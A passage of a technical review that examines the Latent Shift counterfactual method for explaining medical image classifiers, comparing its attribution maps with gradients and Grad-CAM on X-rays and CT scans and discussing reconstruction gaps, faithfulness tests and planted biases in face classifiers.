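| Cardiomegaly | XRV-all | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Cardiomegaly | JF Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Atelectasis | XRV-all | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | JF Healthcare | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Effusion | XRV-all | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Mass | XRV-all | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
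| Pneumothorax | XRV-all | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Latent Shift had the highest IoU in six of the 14 combinations. Input gradients, the simplest method, had or shared the highest IoU in another six, including cardiomegaly on all three classifiers and every finding on the JF Healthcare classifier. Guided backpropagation had the highest in the other two. An appendix adds iterative deletion, which removes the pixels with the largest gradients and runs the image through the classifier again. It beat plain gradients in only two combinations, each time by 0.01.

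Cohen and colleagues concluded that Latent Shift gives attributions similar to those of the other methods. This conclusion is fair, so the study gives no reason to prefer Latent Shift for finding where a disease is.

On cardiomegaly, the Latent Shift map may have lost some overlap with the expert's box because it marks a ring at the heart's border. The box also contains the heart's interior, which hardly changes in the counterfactual, and leaving that area unmarked reduces the overlap.

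Overlap also doesn't capture differences between classifiers. On one X-ray that both JF Healthcare and XRV-all scored positive for cardiomegaly, the Latent Shift map for JF Healthcare lay mostly on the right side of the patient's heart, while the map for XRV-all covered both sides. The videos showed the same difference. If JF Healthcare relies on one side of the heart, an accurate map will overlap less with a box around the whole heart. The gradient maps of the same X-ray were speckled, and users often blur such maps to make them readable. The Latent Shift maps were smooth without blurring.

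### ACAT on brain and lung CT scans

Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues made a similar comparison on CT scans in *ACAT* (2023). They wanted to improve a classifier by feeding it maps of where to look, so they needed maps that could find small lesions in large scans. Latent Shift, the existing method closest to theirs, failed to reduce the classifier's probability of a stroke lesion to a low value on several brain scans.

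They show two such scans, both with a starting probability close to 1. They began with a shift size of 0.00001 and doubled it at each attempt. The lowest probability they reached was 0.51 on one scan and 0.46 on the other. They attribute this to the single fixed direction, which may never lead near a point with a low probability.

Their remedy is a search that recomputes the gradient and minimises

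cross-entropy(f(D(z)), target class) + 100 · Σₖ |zₖ − E(x)ₖ|.

The cross-entropy term shrinks as the classifier assigns a higher probability to the target class, here "no lesion". The sum is the L1 distance between the new latent representation and the original one, and it discourages changes that are unnecessary for the new prediction. xGEMs has the same two aims but measures distance between the images instead. Fontanella and colleagues run 20 gradient steps and decode the result. On both difficult scans, the predicted probability of a lesion fell below 0.2 within 20 steps and approached zero with further steps.

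The distance penalty was essential. Fontanella and colleagues repeated the search on one of the scans without it, using five step sizes. Large steps reached low lesion probabilities, but the probability then became unstable and rose again, while small steps never reached low probabilities. Even at their lowest probabilities, all five runs produced images that looked very different from the original scan and made no anatomical sense. With the penalty, the search produced a believable scan with a lesion probability of 0.08, and most of the changes were on the lesion.

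Whether these results count as failures depends partly on the goal. A fall from nearly 1 to 0.51 is larger than the 30% fall that Cohen and colleagues aimed for in 2021, so it would have met their target, but it is too small for someone who needs an image that the classifier labels healthy. The autoencoder may also have put Latent Shift at a disadvantage, because Fontanella and colleagues used one with no bottleneck, and Latent Shift depends on the decoder to filter out meaningless changes.

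The comparison used scans from a large stroke trial, in which radiologists had recorded which of six brain regions contained the lesion. The regions are the territories of three arteries on each side of the brain. A map scored a hit if its brightest pixel in the whole scan lay in the correct region. The classifier was a seven-layer convolutional network trained only to predict whether a lesion was present and on which side.

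| Method | Hits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ACAT's search | 65.05% | 2.03 |
| Input gradients | 61.29% | 2.06 |
| Latent Shift | 58.39% | 2.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 37.52% | 4.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 11.67% | 1.28 |

Fontanella and colleagues tested their own method, which led plain gradients by only 3.8 percentage points. That gap is about 1.3 times its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, so it could be due to chance. The method's 6.7-point lead over Latent Shift is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance. Latent Shift and plain gradients scored too close to each other to rank. Two newer variants of Grad-CAM scored 11.78% and 9.90%, no better than the original.

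The choice of map mattered less for the classifier that Fontanella and colleagues wanted to improve. Its accuracy on brain scans was 72.55% with their own maps as an extra input, 72.16% with gradient maps and 72.04% with Latent Shift maps. The baseline without maps reached 71.39%.

Latent Shift matched expert outlines slightly better than plain gradients did on lung CT scans with signs of COVID-19. Fontanella and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier and measured the IoU with the outlines on 50 scans, with the same size-matching rule as Cohen and colleagues. Fontanella's search scored 0.520, Latent Shift 0.512, plain gradients 0.502 and Grad-CAM 0.500.

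These values are probably not comparable with the much lower ones for chest X-rays. Fontanella and colleagues also report the Dice coefficient, another overlap measure. For a single region, Dice equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.52 should give a Dice of about 0.68, but they report 0.54. Both numbers would make sense if each is an average over the lesion and the background, with an IoU close to 1 for the background and only about 0.04 for the lesion. If so, all the methods located the lung lesions poorly, though Latent Shift did slightly better than plain gradients.

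### The map, the mask or the classifier

The pneumothorax result from 2021 is the hardest to interpret. XRV-all ranked the images fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78, but for all four methods, almost none of the highlighted pixels lay inside the experts' outlines. Cohen and colleagues offer three explanations: the classifier relies on a spurious correlation, the outlines are wrong, or the classifier responds to another disease that often accompanies pneumothorax. The maps could also be wrong. Cohen and colleagues write that they "cannot conclude which one is in error". They also found that larger bottlenecks raised the IoU but made the edits look worse, which gave them another reason to distrust the measure.

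The ambiguity arises because IoU measures how well a map matches an expert's region, while the map is supposed to show what the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier detects pneumothorax from the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. An accurate map would mark the tube and score close to zero, while an inaccurate map that always marked the edge of the lung would score well and hide the classifier's reliance on the tube.

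In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) examined how much such scores reveal about class activation maps and Grad-CAM, two closely related methods. The expert regions are one source of error. Cohen and colleagues took their boxes from the NIH collection, where a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding that software had extracted from the report. In another collection, CheXlocalize, two groups of radiologists outlined the same findings, and one group's outlines had a median area of only 68% of the other's. Even if the smaller outline lay entirely inside the larger one, their IoU would be 0.68, so a score of 1 is not a realistic target.

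Some overlap is also expected by chance. Qiu reports that an NIH box covers about 8% of the image. Pixels chosen at random would have an IoU of about 0.04 with a region of that size, which is not far below several of the atelectasis scores from 2021.

Anatomy can raise the baseline score much further. Qiu drew a box around the highlighted part of each map, then moved it to a position unrelated to the map, such as the centre of the image. For cardiomegaly, a fixed box passed every time, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Passing required only a tenth of the predicted box to overlap with the expert's box, so the result does not show that a fixed box would have reached the IoU of 0.35 in the 2021 study. But every method in that study scored best on cardiomegaly, and the study had no such control, so some of the overlap may reflect where hearts are. The same concern applies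 to the stroke scans, because Fontanella and colleagues compared the maps with each other and not with a fixed guess.

The class activation maps and Grad-CAM maps of three classifiers beat the repositioned boxes on only two to four of the seven other NIH findings. Radiologists can pass this test. When Qiu treated one group of radiologists in CheXlocalize as the method and the other as the reference, the radiologists beat repositioned copies of their own boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings.

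Qiu tested a map that does not use the classifier. It compares each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 reference X-rays and highlights whatever looks unusual. Averaged over the eight findings, it reached an IoU of at least 0.1 with the expert boxes in 50% of cases, compared with 48% for class activation maps of a DenseNet-121 and 53% for Grad-CAM. The overlap score therefore barely distinguishes a map that cannot explain the classifier's predictions from maps that use the classifier. Qiu then multiplied this map by a class activation map. The combination overlapped better with the expert boxes, but it agreed least of the three methods with a test that covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed. Qiu developed the combined map on the same boxes used to score it, so its gain in overlap is less certain than the results about the standard maps.

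### Resetting the classifier's weights

Cohen and colleagues also ran a test that does not need regions marked by experts. It comes from Adebayo and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that even a convincing attribution map may depend only weakly on the network it is meant to explain. The researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the original map reflects what the network has learned, the recomputed maps should soon stop resembling it.

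Cohen and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled the original by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They used 40 NIH X-rays and ignored the signs of all the maps because latentshift-max maps are unsigned. The correlation fell fastest for latentshift-max as the network lost its trained weights. Guided backpropagation changed the least and still produced a very similar map after a significant part of the network had lost its trained weights. The pattern was much the same for all the findings they tested.

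This shows that the Latent Shift map depends on the classifier's weights, so it does not merely trace edges in the X-ray or structures that the decoder can easily change. It does not show that the map is correct, because a program that returned fresh random noise every time would lose its correlation immediately and outscore every real method. A map can also depend entirely on the weights and still omit the main evidence, as in the three-pixel example, where the decoder could not produce the most important pixel.

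### Tests of attribution maps in 2026

Researchers have since looked for more direct tests of whether a map reflects what the classifier uses. A common test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the classifier's confidence should drop quickly.

The outcome of a pixel-removal test depends on how the researcher removes the pixels. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven map methods on a breast MRI classifier, a vision transformer with a test accuracy of 57% across three classes. They measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they replaced patches of the scan with an extreme dark value, the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, no better overall than removing patches in random order, which scored 0.355. When they made the transformer ignore the patches instead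 of darkening them, random order scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation under dark masking to the artificial patches, which do not resemble anything in the training data.

A map can also overlap better with a diseased area without becoming more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three kinds of brain tumour, then trained a second version with an extra objective that makes its Grad-CAM maps more consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of maps whose brightest pixel lay on the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. On three removal tests of faithfulness, the new version scored better on one, the old version scored better on another, and the two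 tied on the third.

For pituitary tumours, both versions were more than 94% accurate, but fewer than 13% of the maps had their brightest pixel on the tumour. The same puzzle arose with pneumothorax, and here there is evidence that the classifier could be at fault. Earlier work on the same dataset predicted tumour type from other parts of the image, using clues such as which slice of the brain the scan showed. Akter and colleagues do not claim that their classifiers did this.

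Hospitals want to use these maps to notice when a prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They trained both on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per classifier. On the Stanford images, the brightest point of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map lay on the finding in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for points radiologists marked.

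Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest and checked whether this separated correct positive predictions from false ones. A score of 0.5 means no separation. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps scored 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The classifier's confidence scored higher at all three, with 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the map to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at NIH never improved the detector's score by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the DenseNet's detector worse. LIME and SHAP, the two other map methods they tried, did not make the approach work either.

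All these Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomisation test. After Chapagai and colleagues reset the final layer, the new maps' average correlation with the originals was 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps depended on what the classifiers had learned, but they did not show when the classifiers were wrong. The researchers explain that a confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence, which lies in the chest just as real disease does. They tested only one summary of each map and did not ask radiologists to use the maps, so a trained reader might notice something the measure missed.

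None of the four 2026 studies tested Latent Shift, but the reason Chapagai and colleagues give for the failure would also apply to it. If a classifier mistakes a harmless shadow for a mass, an edit that fades the shadow will look as convincing as one that fades a real mass.

### Two attributes in the same place

The comparisons so far reduce Latent Shift to a map, which discards the information that distinguishes it from the other methods. An example in the appendix of the 2023 paper by Cohen and colleagues shows this loss. They used input gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation to explain the predictions of two facial attribute classifiers, one for a pointy nose and one for a big nose. All three methods highlighted the nose for both attributes, and the maps were too similar to tell which attribute the classifier had predicted.

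Edited images show that the two classifiers respond in opposite ways to the same part of the face. Cohen and colleagues used Latent Shift to lower one classifier's score and recorded how the other classifier's output changed on the same images. They report the relative change, which is the change in the second classifier's output divided by the change in the output of the classifier being explained. When they edited faces to look less pointy-nosed, the average relative change of the big-nose classifier was −0.86, meaning its score rose by almost as much as the pointy-nose score fell. When they edited faces to look less big-nosed, the average relative change of the pointy-nose classifier was −0.42.

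The comparison uses a single example and is somewhat unfair to gradient maps because it shows them without signs. Signed maps might have shown that the two classifiers respond in opposite directions. A latentshift-max map is also unsigned and would probably highlight the nose for both attributes. The edited faces show the nose becoming wider or narrower, provided that the autoencoder can generate both.

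## How much of the classifier's evidence the autoencoder can represent

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured the reconstruction gap by scoring X-rays before and after passing them through the autoencoder, without any latent shift. Each pair of means below comes from 500 images.

| Classifier | Finding | Positive images, original | Positive images, reconstruction | Negative images, original | Negative images, reconstruction |
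|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all | Atelectasis | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| XRV-all | Cardiomegaly | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| XRV-all | Effusion | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| XRV-all | Lung opacity | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| XRV-all | Mass | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| XRV-all | Pneumothorax | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Atelectasis | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
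| XRV-mimic_ch | Cardiomegaly | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Effusion | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Lung opacity | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Pneumothorax | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| JF Healthcare | Atelectasis | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| JF Healthcare | Cardiomegaly | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| JF Healthcare | Effusion | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

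On average, reconstruction lowered the classifiers' scores by 0.12 on X-rays with the finding and by 0.04 on X-rays without it. In 11 of the 14 combinations, X-rays with the finding had a mean score above the cut-off of 0.5, and in 8 of those 11, reconstruction alone lowered the mean below it.

Reconstruction reduced the gap between scores on positive and negative images most for JF Healthcare's classifier. Its mean effusion score on positive images fell from 0.54 to 0.32, and its mean cardiomegaly score on negative images rose from 0.29 to 0.36. Averaged over its three findings, the distance between the positive and negative means shrank from 0.31 to 0.09, compared with 0.25 to 0.19 for XRV-all. These distances don't measure the classifiers' accuracy on reconstructions, which also depends on how widely the scores spread.

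The training data may explain part of the difference. The autoencoder was trained on four X-ray collections, which did not include CheXpert, the source of JF Healthcare's training images. Both XRV classifiers shared at least one training collection with the autoencoder. Cohen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that the autoencoder removes some of the features that cause high scores, which fits the decreases in score but not the increases on JF Healthcare's negative images. On those images, the autoencoder may have removed signs of a normal chest or added patterns that raise the score.

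Latent Shift takes its gradient at the reconstruction, so the edit explains the classifier's prediction on the reconstruction rather than on the original image. Suppose JF Healthcare's classifier gives an X-ray an effusion score of 0.54, and the score falls to 0.32 on the reconstruction, as it does for the average positive image. The video starts from the reconstruction and shows what would lower the score from 0.32. Every frame lacks whatever accounted for the other 0.22, about two-fifths of the original score.

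Reconstruction can change the classifier's output on a particular image even when the mean change across images is near zero, since rises on some images can cancel falls on others. Checking one image takes only two passes through the classifier, one for the original and one for the reconstruction.

### The bottleneck experiment

An obvious remedy is a larger bottleneck, which lets the autoencoder keep more detail. Cohen and colleagues tested this by varying the bottleneck size of a convolutional autoencoder and explaining XRV-all's cardiomegaly prediction on the same X-ray each time. They trained the autoencoder to minimise both squared and absolute pixel errors so that it would capture large and small features.

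Larger bottlenecks reduced the reconstruction error, but they made the edits spotty, and the frames did not blend smoothly. Smaller ones controlled the heart's size but could lose the ribs. The researchers settled on a bottleneck of 4,608 numbers.

The evidence that larger bottlenecks raise the IoU is weak. The paper's main text describes the increase, but the appendix plots results for 10 X-rays with cardiomegaly and shows no strong trend. The researchers also saw IoU fall late in training while the reconstruction error was still improving. They concluded that a low reconstruction error is a sufficient goal only at first, and that learning the last small details probably makes the major features harder to control.

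*Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021) describes a similar conflict in an autoencoder with several layers of latent numbers. Training for pixel accuracy confines the numbers in the shallow layers to tiny regions, where they determine the image almost completely, so changing the class information in the deepest layer has little effect. The method adds a setting that reduces the shallow layers' influence on the image. At one extreme, the decoder uses only the deepest layer, which holds most of the meaningful content, and the edit works but loses detail from the original.

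The choice of bottleneck shapes the explanation. Cohen and colleagues chose an autoencoder that changed the heart over one that produced scattered spots. This was sensible for cardiomegaly, but it favours explanations in which the classifier uses the features a radiologist would use. If XRV-all had relied on faint texture near the heart, the spots might have been the more accurate explanation, and the researchers would have rejected them as a poor edit.

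If the classifier's score falls as the edit shrinks the heart and changes little else, the classifier responds to heart size. But the edit can't establish that heart size matters most to the classifier, because the decoder amplifies whatever it can change easily.

The tuning also limits where the autoencoder can be useful. Cohen and colleagues chose its settings to represent the six findings they studied and expected it to represent others less well. It may also miss spurious correlations that nobody anticipated, since nobody tuned it to represent them.

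### Latent Shift on CT volumes

For the 2025 version of Latent Shift, Cohen and colleagues replaced the X-ray autoencoder with a VQ-GAN, an autoencoder that builds its latent representation from a learned set of code vectors and trains against a discriminator to keep the decoded images sharp. They preferred it to a diffusion model because diffusion models generate an image by removing noise over many steps, which makes their latent space harder to use with existing counterfactual methods.

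Besides saving memory, a 2D autoencoder avoids the shortage of whole scans on which to train a 3D one. Training on random slices also makes the network less likely to learn correlations tied to one view, such as the head or abdomen. The researchers used 1,447,551 slices from 12,686 scans in three public collections, and training took 810 hours on one graphics card. They trained on crops of 128 by 128 pixels after halving the resolution, usually from 512 to 256 pixels a side, so the training images lacked the finest detail of a full-resolution scan.

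The gradient reaches at most 10 to 12 slices at a time, but the autoencoder reconstructs every slice before the classifier scores the volume. A reconstruction gap can therefore arise anywhere in the scan, including in slices that the edit doesn't change. Decoding slices separately can also make neighbouring slices match less well. Cohen and colleagues did not correct this mismatch because they had not found it to be a major problem, though they thought a correction would probably make the volumes more consistent.

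#### A check with a known answer

In the lung-size test, the researchers knew what the explanation should be, since a correct edit that lowers the score has to make the lungs smaller. The lungs looked smaller in the edited scan, and the network that marks lung pixels marked a smaller area.

The smaller marked area is weak confirmation because the edit was designed to lower that network's output, which an adversarial example could also do. The visible change is better evidence. The test also uses a large organ with a clear outline, so it provides little evidence of whether the autoencoder can represent a small lesion.

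#### Finding the fluid slice by slice

Cohen and colleagues explained a classifier that detects pleural effusion from a CT scan. On one scan, they edited five slices at a time and recorded how far each edit lowered the classifier's score for the whole volume. Editing slices 30–35 lowered the score the most, and editing slices 45–50 or 55–60 also lowered it. In all three groups, the edited images showed less fluid at the edge of the lung.

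This gives a location without a pixel map. However, a group with little effect may still be relevant, because the decoder may be unable to change the evidence in those slices.

Cohen and colleagues compared the Latent Shift edit with three attribution maps on slice 45, where the effusion was clearly visible. Input gradients highlighted the fluid, as Latent Shift did, but guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM did not. The researchers acknowledge that this is evidence against those two maps only if the classifier was using the fluid, which the comparison was meant to help establish.

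#### Results on 399 scans

The larger test used 399 labelled scans, with groups of up to 12 slices. The classifier's mean score was 0.24 on the 77 scans with an effusion and 0.05 on the 322 without. Editing lowered the mean score on the scans with an effusion to 0.15, closing about half the gap between the two groups. The paper's text reports a gap of 17 points and a fall of 8, while the means in its table give 19 and 9, but the fall is about half the gap in both cases.

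For each scan, Cohen and colleagues reported the lowest score reached by editing any single group of slices. A scan of 100 slices allows nine such edits, and reporting only the best one makes the average fall larger than a typical edit would produce. But fluid often extends over many slices, so editing one group at a time may understate how far the score would fall if the whole effusion disappeared. Larger groups did seem to lower the score further.

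The study doesn't report the score of the unshifted reconstructions, so we can't tell how much of the 0.09 fall came from the autoencoder alone. In the 2021 X-ray study, reconstruction lowered the mean effusion score on positive images by 0.09 to 0.22, depending on the classifier. The CT autoencoder is a different network and may lower the score less, and the visible reduction in fluid suggests that the shift also had some effect. But editing also lowered scores on scans without an effusion, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the edit removed fluid. Cohen and colleagues did not validate the method clinically, and they warn that their public training scans may not represent scans from other hospitals.

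### Training the decoder to preserve the score

The autoencoders in both studies learned to reproduce images without any information about the classifier, which *Explaining in Style* (2021) shows can be a drawback. Its system, StylEx, instead trains an encoder together with a StyleGAN generator and penalises any difference between the classifier's output on the original image and on the reconstruction. The generator also receives the classifier's output on the original as an input.

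The study compared StylEx with a version trained without the classifier. It measured how often changing up to ten features of the generated image could reverse the classifier's prediction, using 1,000 images per task. The classifiers were MobileNets with at least 95% test accuracy.

| Task | Reversed, trained without the classifier | Reversed, trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
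| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Involving the classifier in training the generator made almost no difference on faces but was essential on retinal images, where the generator trained without it produced only healthy retinas. A general-purpose decoder may therefore be good enough for evidence as large as a beard or an enlarged heart but still miss small, local signs of disease.

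The retinal result doesn't prove that StylEx preserved each patient's own lesions, because the generator receives the original score and could add typical signs of disease to match it. The comparison removed this input and the penalty together, so it cannot separate their effects. StylEx also needs a new generator for every classifier, which Latent Shift was meant to avoid. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) requires less training because it keeps the generator fixed and fine-tunes the encoder to reduce reconstruction error, but this does not single out the details the classifier uses.

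*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using the classifier's own feature layers as the encoder. These layers stay frozen while a decoder learns to turn the features into an image that gives the same prediction. The latent representation then holds everything that the classifier's final layer uses, but it lacks some of what is needed to draw the image, and on larger pictures the results were blurry or artificial. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore added connections that carry fine detail from the classifier's earlier layers to the decoder, with a mask that limits where the edit can change that detail.

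Their experiments also showed that a decoder trained to match the classifier's scores can do so without showing a person any of the evidence behind them. When they added a standard penalty for differing from the original image, the decoder learned to change the prediction with imperceptible noise. Replacing it with a penalty based on relative distances between images did not completely solve the problem. They report that the first image to cross the decision boundary in their blood-cell example was still adversarial.

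The gap also disappears if the classifier never sees the original image. In *MedDiME*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a classifier directly on the latent representations from a fixed autoencoder and edit those representations with a diffusion model. On skin-lesion images and chest X-rays, this classifier matched or beat one trained on pixels, so the autoencoder kept enough information for those tasks. But the edits explain the new classifier, not a pixel classifier that a hospital already uses. Fine detail also remained a problem. Zeng and colleagues tested removing pacemakers from X-rays but not adding them, because current diffusion models struggle to draw realistic ones.

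### Putting the lost detail back

A simpler correction leaves the autoencoder as it is and adds back what it lost. The difference between the original and its reconstruction, x − D(z), is called the residual. Adding it to every frame of a Latent Shift video gives

x″_λ = x + D(z_λ) − D(z).

At λ = 0, the two decoded terms cancel and the frame is the original image, so the reconstruction gap is zero even if the autoencoder is poor. The gradient should then come from the classifier's response to the original image.

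Image-editing methods used this form before Latent Shift. *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) trains a network to generate only the change and adds it to the original image. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) does the same for heart recordings with an autoencoder whose decoder outputs the change. Both train the editing network for a particular classifier, whereas the formula above would work with an existing autoencoder.

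Researchers who edit the internal activations of language models face the same problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends keeping the residual, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction can alter the model before any intended edit. It also warns that the edited state may never occur naturally.

In the invented three-pixel example, the classifier's raw score is x₁ + x₂ + 5·x₃, and the decoder cannot produce the third pixel. Without the residual, the video ends in a black image with a score of 0. With the residual added back, it would start at the original image (1, 1, 1), with a score of 7, and end at (0, 0, 1), with a score of 5. The edit still wouldn't reveal the third pixel's importance, but the viewer could tell from the high remaining score that most of the evidence was untouched.

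On a real X-ray, the residual contains sharp edges that the decoder blurred, which stay in their original positions. If the edit shrinks the heart, a faint outline of the old border could remain. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) avoids part of this problem by marking the pixels that changed most, regenerating that region and leaving all other pixels unchanged. Inside the marked region, the image still depends on what the generator can produce.

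Diffusion models offer another way to keep the original detail. They can invert an image by finding the noise from which the model would regenerate it. *PRISM* (2025), a medical image editor based on Stable Diffusion, checked this step much as the 2021 X-ray study did, by running a classifier on original and regenerated images. The changes in the classifier's raw scores were close to zero, a much better result than the 2021 autoencoder's, although the images and the classifier were different.

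A common inversion method blurs fine detail, so *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) uses one that stores the noise the model needs at every step and replays it during decoding. If the edit is zero, this reproduces the original image exactly.

The edit changes only the latent representation. The stored noise contains whatever that representation leaves out, such as pose, layout and texture. Bender and colleagues say they observed this division but that the method does not guarantee it. If a classifier relies on texture that only the noise contains, the unedited image will still receive its full score, but the edit cannot directly change that texture.

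## Experiments on classifiers with known biases

It is hard to judge whether an edit reveals the features a classifier uses when those features are unknown. Researchers can get around this by deliberately making a classifier depend on a feature unrelated to its label, editing images to change its prediction, and checking whether that feature changes. Cohen and colleagues tested Latent Shift this way on face classifiers in a 2023 paper, whose final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

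### Counterfactual alignment

In their 2023 work, Cohen and colleagues aimed to find spurious correlations in a trained classifier without its training data. A spurious correlation may affect only the few images in which rare features occur together, and finding those images by eye among thousands of edited faces is impractical, so the researchers used other classifiers to check the edits.

As in the comparison of the pointy-nose and big-nose classifiers, Latent Shift lowers the score of one classifier, the base classifier, and the edited image then goes into a second. If a smiling score falls and an arched-eyebrows score falls with it, the edit changed something to which both classifiers respond. Cohen and colleagues call this counterfactual alignment and measure it by the relative change:

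relative change = [f₁(D(z_λ)) − f₁(D(z))] / [f_b(D(z_λ)) − f_b(D(z))]

Here f_b is the base classifier, f₁ is the second classifier, D(z) is the reconstruction and D(z_λ) is the edited image. Suppose an edit lowers a smiling score from 0.90 to 0.30 and an arched-eyebrows score from 0.70 to 0.40. The relative change in the arched-eyebrows score is −0.30 / −0.60 = 0.5. If the same edit raises a big-nose score from 0.20 to 0.35, its relative change is 0.15 / −0.60 = −0.25.

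A value of 1 means both scores moved by the same amount in the same direction, and 0 means the second score did not move. Values can exceed 1, and one pair of face classifiers, for lipstick and heavy makeup, averaged 1.26. Swapping the two classifiers usually gives a different number, because the edit then follows a different gradient.

Cohen and colleagues chose this ratio over a correlation because correlations sometimes gave false alarms. If a second score falls steadily from 0.50 to 0.49 as the smiling score falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the correlation is close to 1, but the ratio is only about 0.02. The ratio becomes erratic when the base score hardly moves, because it divides by that small change. In one experiment they kept only images on which the base score moved by more than 0.6.

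Both differences start from the reconstruction, so the reconstruction gap does not count as a response to the edit.

*Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) proposed a similar measure, the Spurious Correlation Latching Score. The score measures how much the output of a classifier that detects one known spurious feature changes between the original image and the counterfactual. A large change suggests that the disease classifier relied on that feature.

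### A smiling classifier that also responds to eyebrows

To plant a bias, Cohen and colleagues added two face classifiers together:

f_biased(x) = f_smiling(x) + 0.3 · f_eyebrows(x)

They then edited the same face against the ordinary smiling classifier and against the biased one. The first edit did not visibly change the eyebrows, and the relative change of the arched-eyebrows classifier was 0.01. The second visibly changed them, and the relative change was 0.97.

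It would be a mistake to read 0.97 as the eyebrows' share of the biased score. Let Δs and Δe be the changes in the smiling and eyebrow scores. The biased score changes by Δs + 0.3·Δe, so

0.97 = Δe / (Δs + 0.3·Δe),

which gives Δe ≈ 1.37·Δs. The eyebrow score fell further than the smiling score, but it counts for only 0.3 of its value, so it supplied about 29% of the fall in the biased score (0.3 × 0.97).

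The eyebrow score could fall that far because of the latent gradients. The gradient of the biased classifier is the smiling gradient g_s plus 0.3 times the eyebrow gradient g_e. The two must be almost perpendicular on this face, since the edit against the ordinary smiling classifier barely moved the eyebrow score. For a small shift, this gives

Δe / Δs ≈ 0.3 · |g_e|² / |g_s|².

A ratio of 1.37 then requires the eyebrow gradient to be about twice as long as the smiling gradient. That could happen if the smiling classifier was very confident, which flattens its slope, or if the decoder changes eyebrows more easily than mouths. The relative change therefore depends on properties of the image and the decoder as well as the size of the bias, so two classifiers with the same bias can get different values.

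The number is also not fully independent, because the classifier used to detect the bias was the one Cohen and colleagues had added to create it. Any change that lowered that classifier's output would have counted, even an imperceptible one. The visible change in the eyebrows is better evidence, but it comes from one face and from a bias added to the output as a separate term. A network that learns a bias in training may represent it in the same internal units as legitimate features.

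The same arithmetic can remove a classifier's link to another feature. Edits that lowered a heavy-makeup classifier's prediction unexpectedly shrank a person's lips. When Cohen and colleagues added a big-lips classifier with a negative coefficient, the makeup disappeared and the lips kept their size. They then tried to remove the link to big noses from 12 face classifiers by adding β · f_bignose to each and adjusting β until the average relative change was close to zero. On held-out images, the relative change went from 0.25 to −0.01 for the smiling classifier and from 0.25 to 0.00 for the arched-eyebrows classifier. For the attractiveness classifier, it moved away from zero instead. They suspect that this classifier and the big-nose classifier share features that cannot be separated.

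As a side effect of weakening one link, these corrections raised the smiling classifier's alignment with attractiveness from 0.13 to 0.35. The procedure minimised the relative change directly, so a low final value is not independent proof that the bias has gone.

### Training methods that reduce a bias

A harder test uses classifiers that learned their bias from data. Cohen and colleagues compared baseline classifiers, from training set-ups that produce a bias, with versions trained to resist it.

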